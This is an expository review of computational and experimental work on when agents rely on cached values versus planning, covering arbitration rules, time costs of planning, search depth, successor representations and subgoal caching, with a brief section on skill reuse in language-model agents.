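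When only the pictures mattered, the monkeys with amygdala lesions did worst, which suggests that the amygdala helps animals learn about pictures. But when the two kinds of block alternated, these monkeys did better in the picture blocks than those with striatal lesions, and they were the only group to do worse than normal monkeys in the side blocks. A problem with learning about pictures can't explain that pattern. Woo and colleagues conclude that the amygdala sets the initial balance between the two kinds of learning and helps shift it towards the one that fits the current block. Each lesion group had only three or four monkeys. Both kinds of learning work from past rewards without looking ahead, so the study supports arbitration in general but does not show that the amygdala arbitrates between caching and planning.

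### Does the planner have to run first?

The original rule compares the two variances, so the agent seems to need the planner's variance, which comes out of the same search as the planner's estimate. By the time the agent learns that the cached value is more certain, it has already done the planning. Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) argue more generally in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration process* that if estimating the gain from planning itself requires planning, an agent may as well plan every time and do without arbitration.

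This is a serious problem if caching is meant to save computation, but less so for Daw and colleagues, whose rule is designed only for accuracy. A brain with separate circuits for the two controllers could run both and use the better answer. They predict that recordings from each controller's brain areas will show what that controller favours even while the other is directing behaviour.

An agent that wants to avoid the work of planning could judge uncertainty from past prediction errors, as Kim and colleagues point out. Computing a state prediction error requires no search, because the agent only looks up the probability it had assigned to the new state. But *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the model in which the agent combines the planned and cached values at each choice, so it still runs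 the planner. To save any work, it would have to skip planning when the planner's weight is low.

The agent could also use its cached values alone to decide whether to plan. Ding describes a model by Pezzulo and colleagues in which an agent choosing between two actions relies on cached values by default. It divides the uncertainty of an action's value by the difference between the two actions' values, and runs mental simulations only if the result is above a threshold. With an uncertainty of 0.1, cached values of 0.8 and 0.7 give a result of about 1, while values of 0.8 and 0.2 give about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would simulate in the first case and act at once in the second. In other proposals, the agent uses experience to learn when planning is worthwhile.

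### No price on time

Of these replies, only the threshold in Pezzulo and colleagues' model accounts for the time or effort that planning takes. Daw and colleagues suggest that an agent should search further only where it is worth the time, but their simulations leave this out. Lee and colleagues' model favours cached values when everything else is equal, because planning takes more effort, but this bias is added separately and does not follow from the reliability of either system.

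Kim and colleagues tried to measure how the effort of planning affects people's choice of controller by making planning harder. In a task like Lee and colleagues', 24 adults had either two or four options at the second choice, and the results of their choices were either predictable or random. Kim and colleagues expected people to plan less with four options, but people tended to plan more, and turned to cached values only when there were four options and the results were random. Yet in simulations, planning led to better choices than caching in all four conditions. People may have stopped planning in the hardest condition because of the effort, which would be evidence against a rule based on accuracy alone. But if search noise grows with the number of options, people's planning may have been less accurate than the simulated planner's, and the rule could still be right.

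A clearer test would use two actions whose outcomes differ greatly in value, such as a rat pressing a lever for a food it loves or pulling a chain for one it barely likes. As Ding explains, the uncertainty rule predicts that the rat will keep planning however long it trains, because the rule compares the controllers' variances and ignores the difference in value between the foods. A model that compares the expected gain from planning with the reward lost while planning predicts that the rat will eventually act from habit, since planning would almost never change its choice.

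## Choosing by whether planning repays its time, and how deep to plan

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) assumes that planning is accurate but takes time. The agent in its model plans only if it expects to gain more from a better choice than it could earn in the time planning takes.

### Putting a price on planning time

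As in Daw and colleagues' model, the caching controller keeps a distribution over each action's value, and some uncertainty remains no matter how long training lasts.

The agent uses these distributions to calculate what it would gain by learning that an action's true value is q. The highest cached mean is m₁, and the second highest is m₂.

- For the action that looks best, the gain is m₂ − q if q is below m₂, and otherwise 0.
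- For any other action, the gain is q − m₁ if q is above m₁, and otherwise 0.

The agent doesn't know q, but the cached distribution gives the probability of each possible q, so it can calculate the average gain. This is the value of perfect information about that action. For a normal distribution it has a simple formula:

value of perfect information = s × [φ(d/s) − (d/s) × Φ(−d/s)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the action's cached value, and d is the distance between its mean and its rival's mean (m₂ for the best action, m₁ for the others). φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The calculation uses only cached quantities, so the agent can do it before planning.

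An agent that plans gives up R × τ in reward, where R is its average reward per unit of time and τ is how long planning takes. The agent uses planning to evaluate an action if the value of perfect information about that action is greater than R × τ, and otherwise uses the cached mean. It makes this choice separately for each action, so it may plan for one and use cached means for the rest.

Suppose option A is worth exactly 10, and the cached value of option B has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. Without planning, the agent prefers A. There is a 25% chance that B is really worth more than 10, and in those cases it exceeds A by 1.8 on average. Perfect information about B is therefore worth 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45. If the agent earns an average reward of 0.2 per second, planning for one second is worthwhile because it gives up only 0.2, but planning for three seconds gives up 0.6 and is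 not.

Using R × τ as the reward lost to planning assumes that planning delays every later reward. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 per second indefinitely and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per second. Its future rewards are worth 0.2/(1 − 0.999) = 200, and a delay of one second reduces that by 0.2, which equals R × τ. The rule therefore suits an agent that repeats a task many times and earns nothing while it plans. A rat that plans while waiting for the lever to appear loses no reward, so the rule should subtract nothing for its planning time.

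The table shows how changes to the example affect the longest planning time that is worthwhile.

| Situation | Value of perfect information about B | Reward per second | Longest worthwhile planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.45 | 0.2 | 2.3 s |
| Every reward ten times larger | 4.5 | 2 | 2.3 s |
| Only this choice ten times larger | 4.5 | 0.2 | 23 s |
| Standard deviation of B falls to 1 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.04 s |
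| B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.0 s |

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change whether planning is worthwhile, because the gain from planning and the reward forgone while planning grow by the same factor. Raising the stakes of one choice alone favours planning, but only while such high-stakes choices are rare. If they become common, the average reward rate rises too, so time spent planning forgoes more reward.

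### What the time-cost rule explains

The fourth row of the table shows why long training leads to habit in this model. Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever-pressing task with either 40 or 240 training trials before the food became aversive. After 40 trials the agent was still planning, so it immediately stopped favouring the lever. In the 240-trial simulation, the agent had stopped planning after about 100 trials, because the cached values of pressing the lever and of going straight to the magazine had diverged and their distributions hardly overlapped.

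Devaluation did not change the cached distributions, so planning still appeared to have little value and the overtrained agent kept favouring the lever. During the test, the lack of food slowly lowered the average reward rate and brought the cached values closer together, until planning became worthwhile again. The model predicts that an overtrained rat will begin to deliberate again partway through the test, and only then lose its preference for the lever.

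In *[Re] Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed process*, Viejo, Girard and Khamassi (2016) reimplemented the model in Python. They report in ModelDB, an archive of computational models, that their version reproduced the results of this first task. This supports the original computation but adds no evidence about rats.

Rats stay goal-directed when they can choose between two equally good foods (last row of the table). However long they train, the two cached values remain close together and slightly uncertain, so learning either value exactly could still change the choice. If one food is much better, the distributions of the two values separate, so this model and the uncertainty rule make different predictions. In 2011 Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this case.

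Their model also implies, more doubtfully, that a rat will keep planning when two levers deliver the same food, because the levers' values are equal. But uncertainty about how good the food is affects both levers equally, so learning its value could not favour either one. The rule does not account for this because it calculates the benefit of learning one action's value while holding the other's fixed. Planning would help only if the levers might differ in some other way, such as how reliably they work.

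A rule based on time should also explain how long decisions take. Rats in a maze often pause at a junction and turn their heads towards one path and then the other, which many researchers take as a sign of planning. They do this less after extensive training. Daw and colleagues' model runs the planner at every choice, so it doesn't explain why the pauses become less frequent.

Keramati and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's reaction times. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, participants saw one of two symbols and had to decide whether to touch the screen. They responded more slowly while working out the rule than while applying it, and slowed down again when the rule reversed. Their movement time didn't change, which suggests that the extra time went into deciding. The model also reproduces the finding that unpractised people respond more slowly when they have more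 options, while well-practised people do not. However, it predicts that reaction time rises linearly with the number of options, whereas in experiments it rises logarithmically. *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning* notes that neither this model nor the other arbitration models of the time fully accounted for both choices and reaction times.

Dopamine may play two roles in this model. Many researchers think short bursts of dopamine activity carry the reward prediction error, which trains cached values. Keramati and colleagues adopt an earlier proposal that the steady background level, called tonic dopamine, carries the average reward rate. If so, raising tonic dopamine would make animals act as if they lost more reward by spending time planning. Their choices would become faster and more habitual, even before they had learned anything new. Drugs that increase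 dopamine's effects make animals respond more vigorously. But an earlier model by Niv and colleagues, which has no planner, explains this as a trade-off between lost reward and the effort of moving quickly, so the drug results alone don't show that dopamine affects planning.

The average reward rate seems to affect the timing of actions. *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy* reports that the opportunity cost of time influenced when people began unprompted actions. It is less clear which average an agent should use. As *Performance-gated deliberation* explains, time has alternative uses at several levels, such as moving on from a job or from a career, and their value changes with the situation. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their running average can't respond immediately when an animal becomes hungry, although an hour without food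 matters more to a hungry animal.

### The assumption that planning is perfect

The rule assumes that planning always reveals an action's true value. Russek and colleagues describe this kind of assumption as "oracle" knowledge. Keramati and colleagues defend it for devaluation experiments in which the animal has already tasted the devalued food, but admit that it fails when a task is new. The cached values are then very uncertain, so an agent following the rule will plan, even though its planner knows nothing about the task either. The agent would do better to try an action and observe the result.

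Their own simulations also depart from the assumption. The task repeats in a cycle, so a complete search would never end. The simulated planner looks at most three levels ahead and uses cached values beyond that, so errors in the cache can affect its plans.

Because the rule depends only on the cached values, changes to the planner's knowledge cannot make the agent rely less on planning. Keramati and colleagues suggest testing this in a T-shaped maze. The experimenter trains a rat moderately, so that it is still planning, and then places it directly in the rewarded arm a few times, with food arriving at random or not at all. This makes the planner less certain without changing the cached values at the junction. The rat then starts from the opposite side of the maze, so that the turn it has practised leads away from where it found food in training. Their model predicts that the rat will still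 head for where the food was. If it repeats the practised turn instead, the model is wrong and the planner's uncertainty must matter, as Daw and colleagues proposed.

The assumption also makes planning look more valuable than it is. In the example, perfect information about B is worth 0.45, but an agent that can search only a few steps will remain unsure about B, so its search is worth less. An agent that follows a rule based on perfect information will therefore sometimes plan when the benefit doesn't justify the time.

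### Updating a cached value instead of replacing it

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013), in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, drop the assumption that planning is perfect. Their agent decides whether to run mental simulations by comparing the ratio of uncertainty to difference in value with a fixed threshold. When it does simulate, it treats the results as extra evidence about the action and combines them with the cached value:

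new estimate = (cached value + C × sum of simulated results) / (1 + C × N)

C is the uncertainty of the cached value, and N = 3C is the number of simulations. Suppose the cached value is 1 and every simulation returns 5. With an uncertainty of 1, the agent runs three simulations and its estimate rises to (1 + 15)/(1 + 3) = 4. With an uncertainty of 4, it runs twelve and its estimate rises to 4.9. An agent that is more certain of its cached value therefore runs fewer simulations and changes its estimate less.

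Uncertainty also determines how far ahead the agent looks. When uncertainty is above a set threshold, the agent simulates the whole route to the end of the maze. When it is below the threshold, the agent simulates one step and uses the cached value of an action available in the resulting state.

Pezzulo and colleagues based this design on recordings from rats' brains. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular location. When a rat pauses at a junction, the cells for locations along one of the paths ahead sometimes fire in sequence, as if the rat were already running down it. These sequences disappear once the rat knows the maze well.

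The simulated rat had to make two left-or-right turns. When one route reliably led to a reward, the simulations became fewer and shorter and then stopped. They returned after the reward moved. In a maze with noisy rewards, where the best routes to the left and right yielded totals of 3 and 5, the rat kept simulating throughout training. The model reproduces the changes in the recordings, but Pezzulo and colleagues did not fit it to individual animals' choices.

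With the fixed threshold used by Pezzulo and colleagues, how much the agent simulates depends on the scale of the rewards. They list the fixed threshold among the model's limitations. C is a variance, so multiplying every reward by ten multiplies C by 100 but the difference between the actions' values by only ten. The ratio of C to that difference is then ten times higher and the threshold stays the same, so the agent simulates more. Under the rule based on the reward rate, the same change makes no difference.

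### How many steps to search

An agent can also plan a few steps and then use the cached value of the state it has reached, a strategy that Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call plan-until-habit. If the agent searches k steps, the value of a path is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × cached value of the best action in the state reached

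where the r terms are the rewards along the path and γ is the discount factor. With k = 0, this is an ordinary cached value. As k grows, the cached part counts for less and the result approaches full planning.

The agent still has to decide how far to search, and along which path. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) applies the rule that planning must repay its time to each step of the search. The agent estimates how much one further step along each path could improve its choice. It extends the path with the highest estimate if that estimate exceeds the average reward rate multiplied by the time a step takes. Otherwise it stops planning and acts.

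In their model, planning a step deeper helps because the uncertain cached value then lies further in the future and is discounted more. In the example of options A and B, if the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent can predict the rewards along the way exactly, planning one step along B reduces the standard deviation of its value from 3 to 2.4, and planning two steps reduces it to 1.92. If each step takes half a second and the agent could otherwise gain 0.2 units of reward per second, each step forgoes 0.1 units.

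| Steps searched along B | Expected gain | Price | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.03 |

If the agent had to fix the number of search steps in advance, it should choose two. A ten-step search could not be worthwhile, because it takes time worth 1 and the expected gain never exceeds 0.45, the value of perfect information. An agent that could choose only between a ten-step search and the cached value would use the cached value and miss the benefit of a short search.

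An agent that judges one step at a time can still stop too early, like the myopic policy in metareasoning. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the penalty for each step is 0.01. The first step has an expected gain of about 0.005, which is less than its penalty, so the agent doesn't search at all. But twenty steps would have an expected gain of 0.39 and a total penalty of 0.20.

With experience, cached values become less uncertain and each further step of planning is worth less. Sezener and colleagues therefore predict that search gets gradually shallower with training, whereas in the 2011 model the agent switches from planning to habit. Their agent also learns where to search. In a simulated 7 × 7 grid with a goal in one corner, an agent with no experience searched almost evenly in all directions, while one with some experience searched mostly towards the goal.

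The model may explain why people tend to stop considering a path when they meet a large loss on it. Earlier work attributed this to a reflex. Sezener and colleagues argue that a path with a large loss is unlikely to turn out to be the best choice, so searching further along it has little value. Their simulations reproduced people's tendency to abandon a path more often as the loss grew. But the number of search steps in those simulations was random, so the results support the account of where people search but don't test the rule for when they stop.

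Evidence from board games seems to conflict with the prediction that practice makes search shallower. *Approximate planning in spatial search*, which reviews several tasks where people plan only to a limited depth, notes that more expert players search deeper in chess and Four in a Row. The two may be compatible. A rat in a maze meets the same junction hundreds of times, while a chess player often faces positions that no stored value fits exactly. Expertise may also make each step of search faster, so that searching to a given depth takes less time.

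### Time pressure and depth in a three-step task

Most experiments on planning have used tasks too short to reveal partial planning. If the reward is only one or two steps away, a person who plans one step and then relies on a cached value is hard to distinguish from one who mixes full planning with habit. Keramati and colleagues therefore used a three-stage task in 2016.

Participants first chose between two pictures, and each picture led to one middle state 70% of the time and to another 30%. They then made a second choice, which led to one final state 70% of the time and to another 30%. One of the four final states contained a reward, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved to another. One group of 15 people had two seconds to respond at each stage, and another group of 15 had 0.7 seconds.

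The experimenters checked whether people repeated their first choice after finding the reward. A full planner aims for the final state where the reward was. Someone who plans one step aims for the middle state they passed through, because its cached value has just risen. Someone who relies only on cached values repeats the choice that came before the reward. Whether repeating the first choice is right depends on whether each of the two transitions was common or rare.

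| Strategy | Both common | Common, then rare | Rare, then common | Both rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans two steps | repeat | switch | switch | repeat |
| Plans one step, then uses cached values | repeat | repeat | switch | switch |
| Uses only cached values | repeat | repeat | repeat | repeat |

Both groups showed signs of full planning, but these were weaker in the group with less time. That group also showed a stronger one-step pattern after rewarded trials, while the groups did not differ in this pattern after unrewarded trials. Keramati and colleagues also fitted models that mixed the three strategies. In both groups, the best model of the first choice combined full planning with one-step planning and left out pure habit. One-step planning had more weight in the group with less time.

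People who relied more on one-step planning at the first stage also relied more on cached values at the second, where only one step remained. This suggests that the same limit on planning affected both choices. People must have used some estimate of what came after the first step, because that step gave no reward, and a planner that stopped searching there would have had no preference between the two pictures.

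The experiment supports the idea that people combine planning with cached values and search less deeply when they have less time. It doesn't show that they weigh the gain from each step against a reward rate, because a short deadline can cut a search off without that comparison. The groups were small, and the one under time pressure completed 500 trials while the other completed 350. The extra practice might have encouraged that group to use cached values, although the reward moved so often that those values were never reliable for long.

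### Storing predictions instead of values

A planner can also save time by storing where its choices usually lead. The best-known method is the successor representation, which records how often each later state follows the present one. To value an option, the agent multiplies each state's stored frequency by its current worth and adds the results, without simulating the steps in between. If the worth of an outcome changes, the agent's option values change immediately, so it would pass the devaluation test in the lever-pressing task.

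The method fails when the agent's later choices should change, because the stored frequencies reflect its old choices. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, tested whether people rely on it less in such cases. One hundred participants chose between two islands and then between two boats at the chosen island. Between these choices, a random boat visited them, and they saw whether it had treasure. Participants had not chosen an island on those visits, so they could not simply cache the result as an island's value and had to work out what it meant for their next choice.

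At the start, one island's boats paid out 15% and 85% of the time, and the other's paid out 32.5% and 67.5%. Suppose a person has been taking the better boat at each island 90% of the time. The stored frequencies give the first island a value of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78 and the second a value of 0.64, so the person correctly prefers the first.

In one kind of change, the two better boats swapped probabilities, and so did the two worse ones. The same boat remained better at each island, so the stored frequencies gave values of 0.64 and 0.78 and correctly favoured the second island. In another kind of change, the best boat moved to the second island, and the better boat at each island became the worse one. The stored frequencies then gave values of 0.36 and 0.22, which favoured the first island. A planner that considered taking the better boat at each island would get values of 0.675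 and 0.85 and choose the second.

Kahn and Daw estimated how much people relied on stored predictions compared with step-by-step planning. The weight on stored predictions was 0.60 after changes that left the better boat at each island the same, and 0.34 after changes that reversed them. It was lower after reversals for 93 of the 100 participants. Ordinary cached values also influenced choices, but their influence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of change.

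People therefore relied less on a shortcut when it was less accurate, as a resource-rational agent should. But the study didn't measure how much time or effort the shortcut saved, so a rule based on accuracy alone could also explain the result. Kahn and Daw note that a single mechanism with adjustable precision fits the choices about as well as two separate mechanisms.

### A matter of degree

An agent can plan more or less by changing how far it searches, which paths it extends, how many simulations it runs and how much weight it gives the results. The amount of planning can also vary from state to state. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* describes an agent that stops planning when it expects to reach a state where a stored policy has a probability above 0.9. The agent therefore plans further ahead when it is further from a familiar state.

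Planning depth affects how to interpret a devaluation test. After the food becomes worthless, a trained rat that always plans one step and then uses cached values would have no reason to enter the magazine, because one step of planning there reaches the food. It would still press the lever, because one step from there reaches only the state in which food has been delivered, and the best action in that state, entering the magazine, still has a cached value close to 1. An observer would call the rat goal-directed at the magazine and habitual at the lever, although it uses the same method in both places. Daw and colleagues' simulated rats behaved the same way after long training, but in their case different controllers supplied the values of the two actions.

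If the rat has time to search one step further, its search from the lever also reaches the worthless food, and it stops pressing. A test of whether an agent plans should therefore vary how many steps separate the choice from the changed outcome. An agent that responds to changes two steps away may still rely on an outdated cached value for changes further away.

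## Estimating whether a subgoal recurs often enough to store its value

A planner that stops its search partway needs a cached value for the state it has reached, but learning that value takes work, and the planner may never reach that state again. For example, suppose a robot runs errands in a building where one key opens several doors. It can use its map to work out on each errand whether the key would help, or it can store one number for how much having the key is worth and fetch the key whenever that number is higher than the effort of fetching it. Getting the key is a subgoal, and the number is its cached instrumental value, which is worth storing only if the robot will use it often enough.

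### The break-even point

Storing the value costs s once. After that, each lookup costs l, and the robot loses e on average because the stored value sometimes leads it to a worse choice than planning would have. (An error that leaves the choice unchanged adds nothing to e.) Planning costs p each time. All four quantities need the same unit, such as seconds. Over n uses, the totals are

planning each time: n × p

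storing the value: s + n × (l + e)

Each use of the stored value saves p − l − e, so storing pays after

s / (p − l − e) uses

and never pays if e is at least p − l.

With s = 40, p = 5, l = 0.1 and e = 0.9, each use saves 4, so storing breaks even after 10 uses. If p falls to 1.5, each use saves only 0.5 and storing takes 80 uses to break even. If p is 1.0 or less, storing never breaks even, however often the key recurs.

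Reducing the effort of planning can therefore weaken the case for caching, though less so if it also reduces the effort of storing. Suppose s is 40 because the robot plans eight errands, at 5 each, to estimate the key's average value. If each plan takes only 1.5, s falls to 12 and the break-even point is 24 uses instead of 80. That is still more than the original 10, because lookups take as much effort and errors do as much harm as before. If the robot had to plan those eight errands anyway, s is only the effort of recording the result, and storing the value is worthwhile almost at once.

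The error comes from using one stored value for many different tasks. Suppose the key helps on nine errands out of ten, and on the tenth the robot fetches it unnecessarily and wastes 9 units. The average error is then e = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The error grows when the key is useless on more errands.

| Errands on which the key is useless | e | Saving per use | Uses before storing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
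| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 3 in 10 | 2.7 | 2.2 | about 18 |
| 5 in 10 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 6 in 10 | 5.4 | −0.5 | never |

A subgoal that helps with almost any goal has a small e, so it is a good candidate for caching if planning is demanding. For other subgoals, the robot can reduce e by first checking, for example, whether any door on its way has a lock. If the check takes 0.4 units and identifies every errand where the key is useless, each use saves 4.5 units and storing the value becomes worthwhile after about 9 uses. A check that takes more than 0.9 units is not worth making.

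The robot also has to use the value enough times before it goes out of date. If the building changes after every twenty uses on average, storing the value takes 40 and saves about 80. If it changes after every five, storing the value still takes 40 but saves only about 20.

### When the number of uses is unknown

A robot that is new to the building doesn't know how often it will need the key, so it faces what computer scientists call the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent skis each day or buy a pair. The standard rule is to rent until one more rental would bring the total to the purchase price, and then buy.

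For the robot, the rent is the 4 extra units it uses each time it plans instead of using a stored value, and the purchase price is the 40 units it takes to store the value. So it plans nine times and stores the value at the tenth use. In the worst case, the key never comes up again. The robot has then used 45 units on planning, 40 on storing the value and 1 on using it. This total of 86 is 1.72 times the minimum of 50, which it would have used by planning every time. Storing at the ninth or eleventh use would make the worst-case ratio slightly higher. Whatever the numbers, the rule never uses more than twice as many units as the best choice made in hindsight.

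The ski-rental rule assumes nothing about the future, so an agent with evidence about how often a subgoal recurs can do better on average. Suppose the robot had to decide about the key on 3 of its first 20 errands, and initially treated every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then estimates the probability of facing that decision on the next errand as (3 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 0.18. If it has 100 errands left, it can expect to use a stored value about 18 times, so storing it should be worthwhile. If it has 40 left, it can expect about 7 uses and should keep planning each time.

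### Storing a route or storing a value

An agent can store a route to a subgoal, such as the turns that lead to the key, a value for how much reaching the subgoal is worth, or both. The break-even formula applies to each, but the route goes out of date when someone moves the key, while the value goes out of date when the errands stop requiring the key. A robot that has stored only the route still has to work out on each errand whether to fetch the key.

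Knowing which states make good subgoals can save a lot of planning, even without a route or a value. In a search six steps deep with ten actions in each state, an agent that knows a subgoal halfway along can search three steps to the subgoal and three more to the goal, which cuts the number of paths from a million to 2,000. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* reports simulations in which planners tended to lose their place in a long plan, and jumping straight from subgoal to subgoal could determine whether they reached the goal.

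Good subgoals therefore make planning take less effort, which weakens the case for storing their values. If knowing where to break up its errands cuts the robot's planning effort from 5 to 1.5, and s stays at 40, the robot has to use the key's stored value 80 times instead of 10 before storing it is worthwhile.

### What computer programs gained and lost

In 1968 Donald Michie proposed memo functions, which store the answers they compute and return them when the same inputs recur. If the right answer never changes, e is 0. The program had to compute the answer once already, so s covers only the work of recording it, and storing can give a net saving from the first repeat. The answer can be a value, as when a chess program stores the score of a position and later reaches the same position through a different order of moves. However, a memo function can reuse an answer only when exactly the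 same input recurs.

Richard Korf's macro-operators, from 1985, are stored routes. One of his examples was the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame with one gap. The program puts the gap and then the tiles in place in a fixed order. For each place the next piece might be, it stores a sequence of moves that puts the piece in position and leaves the earlier pieces where they belong. The gap needs 8 sequences, the first tile 7, the second 6 and so on, for a total of 35. Together they solve all 181,440 solvable arrangements, so each sequence helps solve thousands of them. The solutions are often longer than the shortest ones, and the extra moves count towards e.

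Stored knowledge can also slow a planner down. The planner PRODIGY learned rules from past problems about which branches of its search to try. Before using a rule, it had to test whether the rule applied, and often the rule didn't. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, concluded that a rule helps only if it saves more time in total than its tests take. Suppose a test takes 1 unit of time, and the rule applies at one decision in a hundred and saves 50 units each time. The planner then spends 100 units on tests for every use, so l is 100 and each use loses 50. More uses at the same rate only add to the loss. Minton called this the utility problem, and PRODIGY dealt with it by estimating how much time each rule saved and how much its tests took, then keeping only the rules that saved more.

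The utility problem arises again in AI agents built on language models. Many of these agents store "skills", written procedures that they load into their prompts for similar tasks. Skills are therefore closer to routes than to values. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), making a skill used a median of 363,600 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes). Each reuse saved about 139,000, so roughly three reuses made up for the tokens used to make the skill. But this saving was measured against using skills written by people, so we can't use it to work out when making a skill takes fewer tokens than planning from scratch.

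Skills often bring no benefit because the agent can already do the task. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that in 142 of 199 tasks, even the right skill added cost without changing correctness. *Learning by Doing* (2026) found that skills raised the share of tasks solved in all 26 comparisons, but on one set of short tasks they usually made each success more expensive. An index of 62 skills added about 2,300 tokens to every model call, even when the agent needed no skill, just as PRODIGY had to test its rules even when they didn't apply. On long tasks, the steps saved outweighed the extra tokens.

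Pruning the store may help. *EASE* (2026) describes a system that kept 34 skills on average, while a comparable system kept 58. On simulated household tasks, its agents succeeded 3 to 5 percentage points more often and used 4.5% to 17% fewer tokens. The system also edited its skills differently, so the smaller store may not account for the whole improvement. But agents should confuse skills less often when there are fewer of them, since *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents became much worse at picking the right skill when the store contained similar but wrong ones.

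### Fragments that people reuse

The best evidence that people store routes comes from *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Faulkner and colleagues, 2015). Participants started in one of six places and planned three to five moves. Most moves won or lost a few points, but three lost 70 and one won 140. Participants tended to split the journey into pieces that ended with the 140-point move, which reduced the computation nearly as much as any split could. Each person also came to favour particular sequences of moves for reaching a subgoal.

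Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, note that the sequences people reused depended on their early experience with the task. People had probably stored routes, since we would expect early experience to matter much less if everyone had planned afresh each time. The result doesn't show that they stored a subgoal's instrumental value, because the move they aimed for earned 140 points itself.

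Participants lost few points by taking these shortcuts. On one five-move journey, the best route included the 140-point move twice and lost 210 points along the way, for a total of 70. Participants most often took the second-best route, which earned 60. Reusing fragments may not be the only reason, since people also tend to abandon a path after a large loss, which would have steered them away from the best route.

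In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had 171 people write programs that made a robot walk around a grid and switch on lights. Participants could store a sequence of moves as a subroutine and call it wherever they needed it, so their programs showed which routes they stored. They earned more for shorter programs, yet they reused subroutines more than that incentive explains. On one task, 19 people wrote a 16-instruction program that relied heavily on a single subroutine. Three people wrote a 15-instruction program that made the robot take the same steps but used more subroutines, each less often.

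A preference for familiar subroutines may help because every stored route adds an option to consider. An agent with three possible moves in each place has 81 sequences of four choices to examine. Adding two useless routes in each place raises that to 625. Correa and colleagues suggest that concentrating on routes that were useful before keeps the search manageable. Their study supports reuse of routes, but because the participants wrote their subroutines down, it provides little evidence about what they would store in memory.

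### Subgoals that people choose

People also seem to be good at choosing subgoals. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) works out which subgoals an agent should store routes to, given all the tasks it will face. The best set minimises the average number of attempts the agent needs to find a solution. In a simulated building with four rooms, an agent with stored routes to the doorways learned much faster than one with no stored routes. An agent with routes to the corners learned more slowly than either.

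They then had 40 people learn which locations in a ten-location town were next to each other, without ever seeing a map. The town had two halves joined by a single link. Before making any deliveries, participants chose where to put a bus stop that they could later reach from anywhere. They were 4.4 times as likely to pick the locations at either end of the link as the other locations, after adjusting for chance. A cached value can't easily explain this, because nobody had yet earned anything by passing through those locations. Participants probably worked out the advantage from the layout.

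In two smaller experiments, with 10 and 21 people, participants tended to think of the bottleneck first when planning a route, and were faster to recognise that it lay on a route. In a fourth experiment, 35 people solved a puzzle with two equally short solutions. Solway and colleagues' theory divides the puzzle into three regions. Seventeen people usually chose the solution that crossed between regions once, and seven usually chose the one that crossed twice. The theory assumes that agents reuse stored routes, but these experiments test only which subgoals people choose.

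Which tasks recur also affects how people divide up a map. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, had 87 people make 80 trips on a ten-station subway. A quarter of the trips had random stops, and the rest repeated three journeys, each within a different part of the network. On a test trip with two equally long routes, 58 people set off on the route that crossed fewer boundaries between those parts. Stored routes don't explain the preference, because none of the repeated journeys began at the test's starting station. Cached values would have favored the other route, because one of the repeated journeys had ended at its first station.

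With one station removed, 53 of 78 people still took the preferred route, even though it was longer than the alternative. A control group that had practised only on random trips did not show this preference. In another experiment, with 127 people, the preference reversed after the recurring journeys changed. These experiments show that people adapt their map to the tasks they meet most often, even though the adapted map sometimes misleads them. They are evidence that people store groupings of places, which are different from stored routes or values.

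Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, showed that a subgoal can be worth having even if the agent stores nothing else about it. In their theory, the agent plans every task afresh, and a good set of subgoals minimises route length plus search time, averaged over all the tasks the agent might face. Whether a subgoal helps depends on the search method. A subgoal halfway along the route speeds up two systematic searches but slows down an agent that searches by wandering at random, because the agent might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

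An experiment tested the theory with 806 people and 30 networks of eight places. After 30 practice trips, participants said which places they would use as subgoals. Among the theories based on what subgoals are for, the best predictor of their answers was the one that chose subgoals to minimise the time a systematic search takes. A simpler rule, choosing the places that lie on the most shortest paths, predicted the answers even better. Extra short trips made the number of visits to a place differ from the number of shortest paths through it, and visit counts predicted the answers less well. An agent deciding what to store should therefore count how many of its tasks a subgoal would help with, which can differ from how often it has visited that subgoal. The answers were self-reports, and the instructions had encouraged people to set subgoals.

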